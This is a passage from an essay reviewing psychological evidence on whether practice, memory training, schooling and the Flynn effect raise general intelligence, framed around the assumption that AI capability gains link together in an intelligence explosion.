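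If abilities become correlated by helping one another, the general factor should grow stronger early in life. Gignac tested this in *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory* (2013), using data from 5,200 people aged 2.5 to 90. The factor strengthened only weakly up to about age 10, and much or all of the increase may have come from differences in the number of tests at each age. Gignac concluded that the data failed to confirm mutualism, but acknowledged important limitations. The result is weaker evidence against mutualism if the factor forms very early. When van der Maas and colleagues raised every *M* (the strength of one ability's effect on another) to 0.065 in their model, the factor reached full strength before average ability began to rise.

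### Shared bottlenecks

Kovacs and Conway propose a different explanation, which they call process overlap theory. Every test requires processes specific to its content, such as verbal or spatial ones, and executive processes, such as controlling attention and keeping a goal in mind. Scores on different tests are correlated because many tests use these executive processes. There are several executive processes, and no single one has to be involved in every test.

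Kovacs and Conway (2019) describe the executive processes as a bottleneck. Weak ones make failure likely on any kind of test, though strong ones don't guarantee success. For example, suppose a verbal problem has an executive step and a verbal step, and a person must get both right. Someone who succeeds at the executive step 50 percent of the time and the verbal step 90 percent of the time will solve 45 percent of such problems. If their success rate on the executive step rises to 90 percent, they will solve 81 percent, and problems of other kinds will become easier too. Someone who already succeeds at the executive step 99 percent of the time will gain almost nothing by improving it. That person needs better verbal skills, which won't help with problems about shapes.

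If the theory is right, better executive processes bring broad gains to people who were weak in them and small gains to people who were strong. Better processes for one kind of content help only with that content. Either improvement could raise a matrix score.

Experiments on goal neglect support the idea of a bottleneck. Duncan and colleagues asked people to read letters aloud from one of two streams on a screen and to switch streams at a signal. Nearly everyone with a fluid-reasoning IQ below 85 sometimes ignored the signal, while almost no one above 100 did. Those who ignored it could still repeat the instructions afterwards, so they had understood what to do but failed to keep it in mind.

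The theory also implies that abilities are less strongly correlated among high scorers, who have fewer executive weaknesses limiting all their abilities. Van der Maas and colleagues reported in 2006 that studies had not found this consistently, while Kovacs and Conway, citing a 2017 meta-analysis, treat it as established. If Kovacs and Conway are right, the human evidence for the link is weakest at the top of the range, and the argument for an intelligence explosion depends on the link holding far above it.

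### A summary with no single cause

Shalizi thinks that *g* summarises test scores without explaining them. He illustrates this with data on ten attributes of cars. The main factor is roughly a car's size, and it correlates positively with price, weight, length, horsepower and everything else except fuel economy. If a mechanic fits a more powerful engine, the car's value on this factor goes up even though the car is no longer than before, because horsepower is one of the attributes summed to calculate it.

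When all the tests in a set correlate positively with one another, a theorem guarantees that they all load positively on a leading factor. That factor may have no single cause. The educational psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued this against Spearman for decades, beginning with dice experiments, according to *A gaggle of g's*. Shalizi repeated the argument on a computer by giving 1,000 imaginary people 2,766 independent abilities and 11 tests, each of which added up between 232 and 882 of the abilities. A single factor described nearly half of the variation in scores, and a standard statistical check indicated no need for a second. Improving one ability would slightly raise scores only on the tests that use it.

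In another of Shalizi's examples, verbal, spatial and problem-solving skills depend on separate parts of the brain, and training one doesn't improve the other two. The three skills could still be correlated, because good nutrition and schooling help all of them. The general factor would then measure the quality of a child's environment. Scores of AI systems could similarly rise together if the developers with the most money improved each skill separately.

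Shalizi accepts that a common cause may exist, but he denies that the correlations are evidence for it and thinks the idea fits very badly with what researchers know about the brain and the mind. He admits that Thomson's model is too tidy, since real intelligence tests fail the one-factor check that the model's imaginary tests passed.

None of these accounts guarantees that a person who gets better at reasoning will get better at most other things. All of the accounts were designed to explain the same correlations, so those correlations can't show which one is right. Experiments that raise one ability and then measure the others, such as training studies, are more informative.

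### Whether there is one quantity to track

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel raise a more basic doubt about whether intelligence can be expressed as a single number. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in different environments, and call it more general the wider the range of goals and environments. Turning this into a number would require a list of task types, a weight for each, a way to score performance and a formula to combine the scores. One set of choices might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, and another, about equally plausible, might give a very different figure. They therefore reject what they call the linear model, which places every intelligent being on one scale.

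In their view, IQ tests don't solve this problem. At best, skill at such puzzles correlates with some broader capacity in humans, and that is weak evidence about a machine with a different pattern of strengths. They also caution sceptics that a strange mistake on one task doesn't show that a system has low general intelligence, just as optical illusions don't show that people do.

The choice of weights matters especially for claims about growth. Suppose a system scores 10 for programming and 10 for planning, and its successor scores 40 and 10. With equal weights, the average rises from 10 to 25. If programming counts for 90 percent, it rises to 37, and if programming counts for 10 percent, it rises to 13. General intelligence has therefore grown by a factor of 2.5, 3.7 or 1.3, depending on the weights.

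*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a 2018 forum post, makes a related complaint about Bostrom's argument. Bostrom relies on a broad notion of intelligence, covering most human cognitive tasks, when he says that a superintelligent machine would be good at designing AI, but he needs a single quantity to put into an equation when he says that its intelligence would grow exponentially. A commenter replied that the single quantity is a distraction, because an AI system could improve several abilities at once.

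The mutualist model shows that the commenter's idea is mathematically possible. If all 16 abilities have the same limit and starting level, and every *M* is greater than 1/15, the mutual help outweighs the limits. The abilities then grow faster and faster and, in the equation, reach infinity in a finite time. Van der Maas and colleagues call unlimited growth unrealistic and avoid it in their simulations of people. Still, an explosion doesn't strictly require one general ability, only abilities that help one another strongly enough. A score on one test contains no information about how strongly they do.

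The best reply to Chilson and Schwitzgebel is that an average can be informative without measuring a single thing. Kovacs and Conway compare IQ to socioeconomic status, an index that combines income, education and social standing. High status doesn't cause anyone to have a degree or a large income, but the index still helps predict how people's lives will go. Van der Maas and colleagues likewise accept *g* as an index, as long as nobody mistakes it for a single underlying process.

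An index is less arbitrary if different ways of building it agree. Kovacs and Conway cite a 2004 study by Johnson and colleagues, which found that sufficiently diverse sets of tests produced identical general factors. Shalizi says that different sets would agree only by luck. He is right that the mathematics doesn't guarantee agreement, but a finding of agreement is still evidence about people. He also points out that a new test is unlikely to be accepted unless it correlates with the old ones, so some of the agreement may come from the way psychologists choose tests.

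No such agreement is guaranteed for machines, but some comparisons don't depend on the weights. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that chess programs are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure. In the programming example, every average that gives programming some weight puts the successor ahead, and the choice of weights changes only the size of its lead. A broad average can therefore support the claim that one system is more capable than another much more easily than the claim that it is twice as intelligent.

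This defence works for an average of many abilities, but a matrix score measures only a few. Across a population, income is a fair guide to socioeconomic status, but a lottery win raises a person's income without changing their education. When a person's abilities differ widely, Kovacs and Conway recommend reporting each ability separately, and they expect such differences to be most common at the highest levels of ability.

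## Do people who raise their scores by practice, training or schooling become more intelligent?

Psychologists have studied people whose scores rose because they took the same test repeatedly, trained on memory tasks or stayed in school longer. In each case, researchers can check what else improved. They call improvement on unpractised tasks transfer. Near transfer is to similar tasks, such as from one memory game to another, and far transfer is to dissimilar ones, such as from a memory game to matrix problems. If raising a score always raised general intelligence, far transfer would be common.

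### Retaking a test

People usually do better on an intelligence test the second time, even without any teaching in between. In meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, the average gain is 0.23 to 0.42 standard deviations, or roughly 3 to 6 IQ points. Scharfen, Peters and Holling (2018), in *Retest effects in cognitive ability tests*, combined 122 studies covering 153,185 people, who took tests up to four times. Scores stopped rising after the third test. How much people gained depended on their age, the time between tests, the kind of thinking tested and how similar the versions of the test were.

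Retest gains are larger when people see identical problems again, so remembering particular problems probably accounts for some of the gain. Someone who had become more intelligent would do better on new problems too. People do improve on new versions of a test, but this may be because they understand the instructions better, divide their time more sensibly and are less nervous. In the equation from the previous section, all of these effects raise *s*, the part of a score specific to the test, without changing *g*.

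A second score can still be more accurate than the first. Suppose a woman misunderstands the matrix format and gets an IQ score of 90, then understands it a month later and gets 105. The 105 is a better guide to her reasoning ability, which has not changed.

Most of this research concerns overall scores, as Pallentin, Rummel and Danner (2026) point out in *Investigating retest effects in cognitive ability tests*. An overall score can rise even if people improved at only one kind of task, so researchers have to compare the gains on different tests to find out whether *g* has risen.

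### The method of correlated vectors

Arthur Jensen, the defender of *g*, proposed a simple way to make this comparison. Researchers list each test's *g*-loading and the average gain on each test, then calculate the correlation between the two lists. If only *g* rose, the gains would be proportional to the loadings and the correlation would be 1. Psychologists call this the method of correlated vectors because each list is a vector.

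Te Nijenhuis, van Vianen and van der Flier (2007), in *Score gains on g-loaded tests*, applied the method to 64 retest studies with 26,990 participants. After correcting for sources of error such as unreliable tests, they estimated a correlation of −1.00 between tests' *g* loadings and score gains, meaning that people gained most on the tests with the lowest loadings. They concluded that the gains did not involve *g*.

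The conclusion may be right, but the method cannot establish it. *Problems with the method of correlated vectors* (Ashton and Lee, 2005) points out that changes in abilities other than *g* can hide a real change in *g*. The table gives an example, using the invented loadings from the previous section. Everyone's *g* rises by 0.3 standard deviations, or 4.5 IQ points, and practice adds a further gain, larger on tests with lower loadings.

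| Test | Loading on *g* | Gain from the rise in *g* | Gain from practice | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrices | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Vocabulary | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Repeating digits backwards | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

The correlation between the loadings and the total gains is exactly −1, the same figure that te Nijenhuis and colleagues obtained, even though *g* has risen. The method can also wrongly indicate a rise in *g*. In the previous section's example, coaching on matrices alone produced gains of 0.6, 0 and 0, which have a correlation of 0.76 with the loadings, although nobody's *g* changed.

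Ashton and Lee also object that a test's loading depends on which tests accompany it. If most tests in a set are verbal, the verbal ones will have higher loadings than they would in a more balanced set. The correlation may then reflect the choice of tests.

Testing for measurement invariance is more reliable, because it checks whether the factor model can account for the size of the gain on every test, not just the order of the gains. In one such analysis, scores improved markedly from one session to the next, but the factor common to the tests could not account for the changes. This is better evidence that retest gains are not gains in *g* than a correlation of −1 is.

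### Strategy on Raven's matrices

In *Do we really become smarter when our fluid-intelligence test scores improve?*, Hayes, Petrov and Sederberg (2015) studied why scores on Raven's itself rise. They recorded the eye movements of 35 people who took the advanced version of the test in two sessions. These movements give clues about strategy. One person may work along the rows and decide what the missing figure must look like before searching for it among the answer choices. Another may keep glancing between the grid and the choices to rule them out one by one.

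Changes in these patterns accounted for about a third of the differences between people in how much they gained, and much of the rest may be luck on the day. After the researchers removed the part of the gains associated with a change in strategy, the remaining improvement was no longer statistically significant. With only 35 people, the study can't rule out that some real gain remained. But it does show that people can raise their score on a leading reasoning test by learning how to look at the problems.

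A better strategy is a form of better reasoning if it helps with unfamiliar problems. Learning to check every assumption in an argument might do so, while learning to read a three-by-three grid row by row probably helps only with grids. The researchers measured gains on a single test, so they could not check which kind of strategy people had learned. Still, the evidence on retesting suggests that the first step of the link assumption, from a higher score to better reasoning, usually fails.

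### Training working memory

Working memory is the ability to hold information in mind while using it, as in mental arithmetic. People with better working memory tend to do better on reasoning tests, so some psychologists hoped to improve reasoning by training working memory. If reasoning scores rose after this training, coaching would be an unlikely explanation, because nobody would have practised reasoning problems.

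In *Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory*, Jaeggi, Buschkuehl and colleagues (2008) had about half of some 70 young adults train on a task called the dual *n*-back. The player sees a square jump around a screen while listening to a series of letters, and has to respond whenever the position or the letter is the same as it was *n* steps earlier. As the player improves, *n* goes up, which makes the task harder. Training lasted between 8 and 19 days, depending on the group. The trained participants improved more on matrix tests than the untrained ones, and those who trained for longer gained more.

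David Moody objected in 2009 that most groups took a matrix test that the researchers had limited to ten minutes, far less than the usual time. Since the problems get harder as the test goes on, few participants would have reached the hard ones. Participants may have become faster at easy problems without becoming able to solve harder ones.

Another weakness was that the comparison group took the matrix tests twice but did nothing in between. Comparing the trained group with this group removes the ordinary retest gain, but not the effect of attending daily sessions and expecting to improve. To remove that effect too, researchers need an active control group, which spends the same time on another demanding task that should not affect reasoning.

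Redick, Shipstead and colleagues (2013) added such a group in *No evidence of intelligence improvement after working memory training*. Their participants did 20 sessions of either the dual *n*-back or a visual search task, while a third group did no training. Both trained groups became much better at their own task, but the *n*-back training did not improve performance on any of the 17 tests of cognitive ability that everyone took.

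Other trials had similar results. *Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence* (2013) gave young adults 20 sessions of either the dual *n*-back or a task tracking moving objects. Their skill at the trained tasks lasted for at least six months, but they did no better than an untrained group on other tests of memory, reasoning, reading or speed. *Working memory training in healthy young adults* (2017) randomly assigned adults to six weeks of memory training, speed training or no training. Scores on two matrix-type tests rose by about the same amount in all three groups. Without control groups, researchers could easily have mistaken this retest gain for a gain in intelligence.

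### Two meta-analyses with different answers

The dispute continued after Au, Sheehan and colleagues (2015) combined 20 studies of *n*-back training in healthy adults. They found an average gain in fluid reasoning of 0.24 standard deviations, or between 3 and 4 IQ points. This small gain would matter if it were real and lasting, especially after only a few weeks of training.

*Working memory training does not improve performance on measures of intelligence or other measures of "far transfer"* (Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme, 2016) drew on 87 studies covering many more kinds of memory training. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* (2023) summarises the results. Trained people improved by about 0.8 standard deviations more than active control groups on the tasks they had practised or very similar ones, and by about 0.3 more on other working-memory tasks. Their average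 advantage in verbal and nonverbal ability, reading and arithmetic was below 0.1.

The disagreement centres on the choice of control group. Training looks more effective when the comparison group has done nothing. Au and colleagues replied that the active and passive control groups in their studies had improved by about the same amount, so expectation could not explain the benefit of training. But Melby-Lervåg and colleagues found that studies with larger gains in working memory did not have larger gains in far transfer, as they should have if better working memory caused better reasoning. Along with the failed replications, this makes the larger meta-analysis more convincing.

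These results rule out a large effect but not a very small one. In the mutualist model from the previous section, a lasting gain in one ability raised each of the others by a sixth as much. At that ratio, a gain of 0.3 standard deviations in working memory would add 0.05 to reasoning, or less than one IQ point. Most of these trials were much too small to detect an effect that small.

### Longer training and training for children

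Ten or twelve hours of practice may be too little to produce a lasting change in an adult's mental abilities. *Training working memory for two years* (Watrin, Hülür and Wilhelm, 2022) tested this with 112 students, in ninth grade at the start, who regularly practised a varied set of working-memory tasks over two years. A control group of 113 only took the tests before and after. The trained students improved on the practised tasks and on a factor that summarised them, but their fluid reasoning and acquired knowledge rose no more than the control group's. The researchers measured each ability with several tests, so the result does not depend on any single test.

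In *Working Memory Training for Schoolchildren Improves Working Memory*, Żelechowska, Sarzyńska and Nęcka (2017) tested training on children, who might benefit more because their abilities are still developing. They gave ten sessions to 42 children aged 8 to 10 and compared them with 27 others. The trained children's working memory improved, but their intelligence scores did not.

In a larger school study, Rode, Robson and colleagues (2014, *Is Working Memory Training Effective?*) trained 156 third-grade children for an average of 17 sessions, while 126 others had ordinary lessons. Children who were good at the training task also tended to have better working memory on other tests, better school results and better ratings from their teachers, so it was reasonable to hope that training would help more widely. Training made the children much better at the task, but its effects on their memory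 and schoolwork were very small and inconsistent.

Some researchers have suggested that transfer occurs only in people who respond well to training. In an earlier study of children, Jaeggi and colleagues found no overall effect on reasoning, but the children who improved most at the training task also gained more on the reasoning test. *Working memory training shows immediate and long-term effects on cognitive performance* (2014) divided its trained group in the same way and found no such difference. The comparison is weak evidence in any case, because how much people improve is not randomly assigned, and those who improve most may also be the ones who try hardest on every test.

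Some evidence suggests that training transfers to new tasks when children learn a method instead of repeating a task. Chan, Mueller and Masson (2019), in *Far-Transfer Effects of Strategy-Based Working Memory Training*, randomly assigned 64 children aged 6 to 9 to one of three kinds of training in memory strategies or to a control group that did other activities. All three trained groups did better than the control group on a new problem-solving task. However, the study had only about 16 children per group and one transfer task. The strategies may also have been directly useful for that task, in which case the children had learned a widely applicable skill without becoming better at reasoning in general.

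Working-memory training generally did not improve reasoning, so the trials provide little evidence about the second step of the link assumption, from better reasoning to greater general intelligence. The training failed earlier, in a way that resembles a failure of the first step, because a much higher score on a memory task went with only a modest improvement in working memory as a whole.

### Extra years of school

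Schooling is a much bigger intervention than a few weeks of training, and people who spend longer in education have higher IQ scores, partly because children with higher scores tend to stay in education longer. In *How much does education improve intelligence?*, Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018) therefore combined only studies that tried to separate the effect of schooling from this selection effect. They found 42 suitable data sets covering 615,812 people, and grouped the studies by method.

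| Comparison | People | Gain per extra year of education |
|---|---|---|
| People with different amounts of education, adjusted for an earlier test score | 51,645 | 1.2 IQ points |
| People before and after a change in the length of compulsory schooling | 456,963 | 2.1 IQ points |
| Children born just before and just after the cutoff date for starting school | 107,204 | 5.2 IQ points |

Changes in schooling laws come closest to an experiment. Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine between 1955 and 1972, but at different times in different areas, so Brinch and Galloway could compare young men who had been required to stay in school for different lengths of time. They estimated a gain of 3.7 IQ points per additional year of school, using tests the men took on entering military service. Studies of this kind mainly measure the effect on people who would otherwise have left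 school as early as possible, so someone who already has a degree may gain less from another year.

The much larger figure for children near the cutoff date comes from comparing those who are almost the same age but in different school years. Most of them were about 10 when tested, and some of the gain may fade after people leave school. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* (Lövdén, Fratiglioni and colleagues, 2020) suggests that this could explain why estimates based on changes in the law, which usually come from tests of adults, are less than half as large. The gain that remains in adulthood seems to last. In the studies of changes in the law, the effect was no smaller among people in their seventies than among people of 18.

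The lowest figure, 1.2 points, may still be too high. A childhood test score is an imperfect measure of how intelligent someone is when they leave school. If two children have the same score at age 10 and only one later goes to university, that one was probably more intelligent at 18. Adjusting for the childhood score doesn't remove this difference, so the estimate wrongly includes it as an effect of university.

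Eriksson, Sorjonen and colleagues (2024), in *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability*, corrected for the problem in data on 6,766 British people born in 1970. Their estimate of the effect of higher education fell from about 0.9 to 0.4 IQ points per year, and the first two years seemed to help more than later ones. However, the adult test consisted of 23 numeracy questions, which the researchers had to treat as equivalent to an intelligence test. A degree that improved only people's mathematics would therefore have appeared to make them more intelligent.

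This correction applies to studies that adjust for an earlier score, not to those based on school laws. Evidence from genetics also supports a real effect. Researchers can estimate the effect of schooling using genetic variants that are more common among people who stay in education longer, provided the variants do not influence intelligence in some other way. *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease* (2020) used this approach and put the gain at 0.16 standard deviations, or 2.4 IQ points, per year of schooling. It also found that intelligence affects how many years people spend in school.

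There is therefore good evidence that schooling raises test scores, including on material that teachers don't cover. In the studies of children near the cutoff date, a year of school raised scores by 6.2 points on tests of taught subjects such as reading and arithmetic, and by 3.8 points on other tests. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob also found gains on tests of reasoning, memory and speed, taken together. They could not tell whether *g* had risen, because nearly all the studies analysed single tests.

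### General ability or separate skills

Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, addressed this question with a group of 1,091 Scots born in 1936. Most of them had taken an intelligence test at age 11, before they differed much in how long they had been at school. At about 70, they took ten tests, including matrices, story recall, speed tests and a repeat of the one from their childhood. The researchers then compared three models of how schooling might have affected the later scores, all of which took the childhood score into account:

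- In model A, schooling raises *g*, which raises every test score in proportion to its loading.
- In model B, schooling raises *g* and also improves some specific skills.
- In model C, schooling improves specific skills and does not affect *g*.

Model C fitted the data best. It linked longer schooling to higher scores on seven of the ten tests, most strongly to story recall. It showed no link to the other three, which involved repeating digits backwards, rearranging letters and numbers, and reproducing a sequence of positions. All three rely heavily on working memory. If schooling had raised *g*, these scores should have gone up too.

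When the researchers assumed that all of the benefit went through *g* (model A), they got a very different result, an effect equivalent to about 2 IQ points of *g* per year of school. Someone with only an overall IQ score for each person could easily have reported that figure as a gain in general intelligence.

The evidence for model C is not overwhelming. Direct comparisons clearly favoured it, but all three models fitted well and were almost equally good by the usual measures of absolute fit. The participants had taken only one test at 11, so the researchers could not measure how each ability had changed. Nearly sixty years had also passed, and Ritchie and colleagues acknowledge that schooling might have raised *g* earlier in life and the effect then faded. But they cite a study of schoolchildren with a similar pattern, in which school quality affected results in mathematics and English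 but not fluid reasoning, working memory or speed. Lövdén and colleagues likewise report that other studies comparing effects on *g* with effects on narrower abilities have generally favoured the latter.

Matrices were among the seven tests on which people with longer schooling scored higher. If those people had become better at reasoning, the first step of the link assumption held but the second failed, because their working memory had not also improved. If they had only become better at school-like puzzles, the first step failed. A single matrix test is not enough to tell which happened.

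Lövdén and colleagues add that the meaning of the result depends on what *g* is. If *g* is a common cause, schooling does not seem to improve it. If the mutualist model is right, schooling can only improve particular skills, which may then improve others. They also cite studies that followed young people over several years and found that reasoning and academic knowledge each predicted later growth in the other. Other researchers found the same for reasoning and vocabulary in late adolescence. These studies are the best evidence from people that improving one skill can improve others, although something else, such as a supportive home, could have helped both abilities grow.

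### The value of gains in specific skills

If general intelligence means competence across a wide range of tasks, it can increase without any change in *g*. A person who learns to read, calculate, remember a story and interpret a diagram can do more than before, even if they learned each skill separately. By that standard, schooling probably makes people more intelligent, because it teaches many things over many years. That gives no reason to expect equally broad gains when someone raises a single score by working only on that test.

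Specific skills can also matter more to a person's life than *g* does. Ritchie and colleagues argue that better memory or reasoning would be useful at work and in everyday life even without a rise in general ability. More schooling also has benefits beyond test scores. Lövdén and colleagues point to its strong effects on how long people live, and Ritchie and Tucker-Drob cite a study in which a higher school-leaving age improved several measures of health as well as IQ.

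These benefits may have come from something other than the extra IQ points. Schooling also affects people's jobs, income and habits, any of which could improve their health. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob knew of no study that had tested whether the IQ points people gain from education lead to better lives. Most research on the benefits of a high IQ compares people whose IQs differ for many reasons, so it cannot show how much an extra point from schooling improves someone's life.

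## Did a century of rising IQ scores make people more intelligent?

The experiments on practice and training lasted weeks, or two years at most. The longest test of the link assumption in humans is the rise in IQ scores over the twentieth century. Average scores rose in most countries where psychologists measured them, and scores on matrix tests rose most. Psychologists call this the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, a political scientist in New Zealand who documented it across many countries in the 1980s.

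The average IQ is still 100 because publishers reset it whenever they standardize a test on a new sample. The rise appears only when different generations answer the same questions. If 20-year-olds today get more of them right than 20-year-olds did in 1950, they average above 100 on the 1950 norms.

### The size of the rise

*One Century of Global IQ Gains* (Pietschnig and Voracek, 2015) combined 271 samples from 31 countries, with almost 4 million participants tested between 1909 and 2013. The last column of the table shows the total gain over a hundred years at each rate.

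| Kind of test | Example of a task | IQ points per year | IQ points per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning | Matrices | 0.41 | 41 |
| Spatial | Rotating shapes in one's head | 0.30 | 30 |
| Full battery | A mixture of subtests | 0.28 | 28 |
| Acquired knowledge | Vocabulary | 0.21 | 21 |

It is puzzling that the largest gains were on tests like matrices, which need almost no acquired knowledge and which psychologists once called "culture-free". Culture and time spent at school both changed enormously over the century, but these tests seem to depend least on either. The smallest gains were on subtests that resemble schoolwork, such as arithmetic, vocabulary and general knowledge.

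A rise in *g* doesn't explain the pattern either. Suppose matrices have a *g*-loading of 0.8 and vocabulary has one of 0.7, as in the earlier example. A rise in *g* that added 41 points to matrix scores should have added about 36 to vocabulary scores, but knowledge tests gained only 21.

Pietschnig and Voracek conclude that gains were larger on tests with lower *g*-loadings, but they classed knowledge tests as the most *g*-loaded and fluid tests as the least. Raven's matrices, a fluid test, have one of the highest loadings of any single test, so a different classification could reverse the conclusion. Some earlier studies had found a positive relation between gains and loadings, others a negative one, and others none.

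### Flynn's paradox

Taken at face value, the gains imply that earlier generations had implausibly low intelligence. By today's norms, and at the rates in the table, people tested a century ago would average 72 on a full battery and 59 on fluid tests. Psychologists have traditionally treated a score below about 70 as a possible sign of intellectual disability. If scores were spread out as they are now, nearly half the population would have scored below 70 on the full battery, and about three quarters on fluid tests.

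The problem appears even over shorter periods. The encyclopaedia article *Flynn effect* reports that the Americans who took the Stanford–Binet test in 1932 would have had an average IQ of 80 on later norms. The psychologist Ulric Neisser noted that nearly a quarter of them would have seemed "deficient" and hardly any "very superior".

In *What Is Intelligence?* (2007), Flynn put the average IQ for 1900 at between 50 and 70, but he refused to believe that most people at that time were intellectually disabled. They ran farms, trades and households, which people with such scores today can seldom do without help. He had argued similarly in 1987 that if later generations' gains were gains in intelligence, countries such as the Netherlands should have had so many more brilliant people that a cultural renaissance would have been impossible to miss. He saw no sign of one, and concluded that IQ tests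 measure something with only a weak causal link to intelligence.

Flynn's paradox rules out the idea that every point of gain was a point of intelligence. A smaller real gain is still possible, because people's ability could have risen by the equivalent of 10 points while their scores rose by 30. Flynn's later explanation allows for such a gain. He suggested that modern life had trained people to classify things and reason about abstractions, whereas in 1900 most people thought mainly about how to use the things around them. Someone in 1900 who was asked what dogs and rabbits have in common might have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits, but the test gives marks for saying that both are mammals, as a modern child would.

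### Testing the tests across generations

*Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?* (Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues, 2004) tested for measurement invariance between generations in five data sets. Three were Dutch: scores on an adult battery from 1967 and 1999, an aptitude test from 1984 and 1995, and a children's test from 1982 and 1993. The other two came from earlier studies in Estonia and Denmark, which the paper reanalysed.

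Measurement invariance failed, so changes in the underlying abilities could not account for all the gains. Some subtests showed no bias, however, so a rise in the total score mixes real changes in ability with changes in what the subtests measure. Beaujean (2014) therefore treats a difference in average scores as only prima facie evidence of a change in ability.

### Which matrix problems became easier

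Fox and Mitchum (2013), in *A Knowledge-Based Theory of Rising Scores on "Culture-Free" Tests*, looked for the source of the gains inside Raven's test. Its problems differ in how abstract their rules are. In an easy one, identical dots increase in number from left to right, so the solver compares things that look alike. In one of the hardest kinds, every row contains a matching pair, but the items that match and their positions change from row to row, so the solver has to think of the rule "two of a kind". Fox and Mitchum remark that people use the same rule to sort their socks. The rule is familiar, but it is hard to think of when nothing in the picture suggests it.

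Fox and Mitchum predicted that later generations would do better mainly on problems with such abstract rules. To test this, they took the results of 2,256 British adults that Carpenter and colleagues had reproduced and compared them, problem by problem, with those of 1,611 students born around 1990. Most of the British adults were born around 1940. They had done well for their time, and their overall success rate of 60 percent was close to the students' 63 percent. The comparison could therefore show which kinds of problem each group was better at.

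The later group's advantage was greatest on problems with abstract rules (a correlation of 0.60 after allowing for the number of rules in each problem). The advantage had little relation to the number of rules (a correlation of −0.10). Between these two generations, people seem to have improved at finding abstract rules but not at keeping several things in mind.

The two groups were not closely matched. The earlier, British group was mostly male and consisted of air force recruits, applicants for telephone engineering and trainee teachers. The later group was mostly female and consisted of university students in four other countries. Still, Fox and Mitchum found the same pattern when they compared each of the later group's five samples separately with the British group.

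In another study, Fox and Mitchum compared 72 people with an average age of 73 and 151 with an average age of 19. The younger group averaged 17.1 correct answers out of 32, and the older group 10.8. Many wrong answers on the test satisfy some of the rules, so they could estimate how many rules people had found even in problems they failed. Older people had found more rules than younger people with the same score, so the score did not mean the same thing in the two generations.

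Ageing might explain this difference, but later research on tests with series of letters or words separated the effects of age and generation, and again found that the meaning of scores had changed. Researchers who looked only at whether answers were right or wrong could easily have missed the change. In the study of older and younger people, analysing only right and wrong answers indicated bias in 5 of the 32 problems, while analysing how many rules people had found indicated it in 18.

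This evidence partly supports the first step of the link assumption, from a higher score to better reasoning. Looking for a relation that is not obvious is a useful way to reason, and it helps with tasks other than grids, such as the Similarities subtest, which asks how two things are alike. Flynn and Lawrence Weiss gave the example of a child comparing dusk and dawn, who rejects "the sky is half-lit" and keeps looking until she finds that both separate day from night. The average child now scores at the 94th percentile of her grandparents' generation on this test. But a large gain in one approach to problems is a much smaller change than the same gain in reasoning as a whole.

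Armstrong and Woodley (2013) are more sceptical, and compare the Flynn effect to the gains people make by retaking a test. Both effects are especially large on Raven's. Armstrong and Woodley classified 14 tests by how far a few learnable rules can solve their problems, and found that the more a test depended on such rules, the more its scores had risen. The correlation was about 0.60, but with only 14 tests, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to almost 0.9. Their finding also fits Fox and Mitchum's account, since someone who has learned to search for abstract relations will gain most on tests where one problem resembles the next.

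### The case for real gains

People in most countries became healthier, better fed and better educated over the century, and some of this probably improved how well they think. Pietschnig and Voracek found that scores rose by about 0.72 points a year between the world wars but only 0.21 during the Second World War. The slowdown would make sense if hunger and stress hold back mental development, though Pietschnig and Voracek did not test this directly.

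Gains in poor areas also make it less likely that familiarity with tests and technology explains the whole rise in scores. *IQ on the Rise* (2003) reports large gains between 1984 and 1998 in Embu, a rural part of Kenya. The gains were largest on Raven's matrices, as in rich countries. Better nutrition could explain these gains, but so could changes in families and schools.

Norwegian data support an environmental cause. Fox and Mitchum report that the rise appeared within families in a study of 69,000 pairs of brothers, so genetic change in the population cannot explain it. In several countries the gains were also concentrated among people with low scores, as one would expect if disease and malnutrition became rarer, or if more people acquired a way of thinking that high scorers already had.

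Schooling probably contributed, since there is evidence that an extra year raises scores. It cannot be the whole explanation, because Pietschnig and Voracek cite studies in which large gains remained after researchers adjusted for education, and others in which scores rose among children too young for school. They also cite studies that still found substantial gains after adjusting for changes in how people take tests, such as being more willing to guess.

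The evidence from outside intelligence tests is weaker. Researchers have pointed out that top chess players are now younger than they used to be, and that young people do better in bridge tournaments. The numbers of scientific articles and patents have also grown. Greater intelligence would cause changes like these, but each has other likely causes. A young chess player can now train against a computer, and countries publish more research partly because they employ more researchers.

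People probably became better at some kinds of thinking, including one that matrix tests measure. General intelligence may have grown too, as more people learned skills that few had before. The rise in scores exaggerates these gains. There is no obvious reason why malnutrition or schooling would affect matrix scores twice as much as vocabulary scores.

### Slower gains and reversals

The rise in IQ scores has slowed since the 1980s. Pietschnig and Voracek divided the century into periods based on when the rate of gain changed, and these periods differ between fluid tests and knowledge tests.

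| Fluid tests | Points per year | Knowledge tests | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1924–1935 | 0.93 | 1912–1937 | 0.26 |
| 1935–1938 | 0.58 | 1937–1948 | 0.04 |
| 1938–1952 | 0.20 | 1948–1962 | 0.36 |
| 1952–1985 | 0.43 | 1962–1987 | 0.30 |
| 1985–2013 | 0.22 | 1987–2011 | 0.04 |

Other evidence conflicts with this. *Flynn effect* cites a 2014 meta-analysis of Stanford–Binet and Wechsler tests by Trahan and colleagues, which estimated a gain of 2.93 points per decade and found no sign of a slowdown.

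Scores in Scandinavia stopped rising and in some places fell. The scores of Danish men called up for military service rose through the 1960s and 1970s, especially among low scorers. They had levelled off by the 1990s and then declined somewhat, according to Teasdale (2008). He cautions that the published figures combined four subtests, so a change in one kind of reasoning could have hidden an opposite change in another.

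Scores in Norway also levelled off and then fell. Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2018) found both the rise and the fall when they compared brothers born in different years, so the decline does not come from a change in which families have children, and its cause must be environmental.

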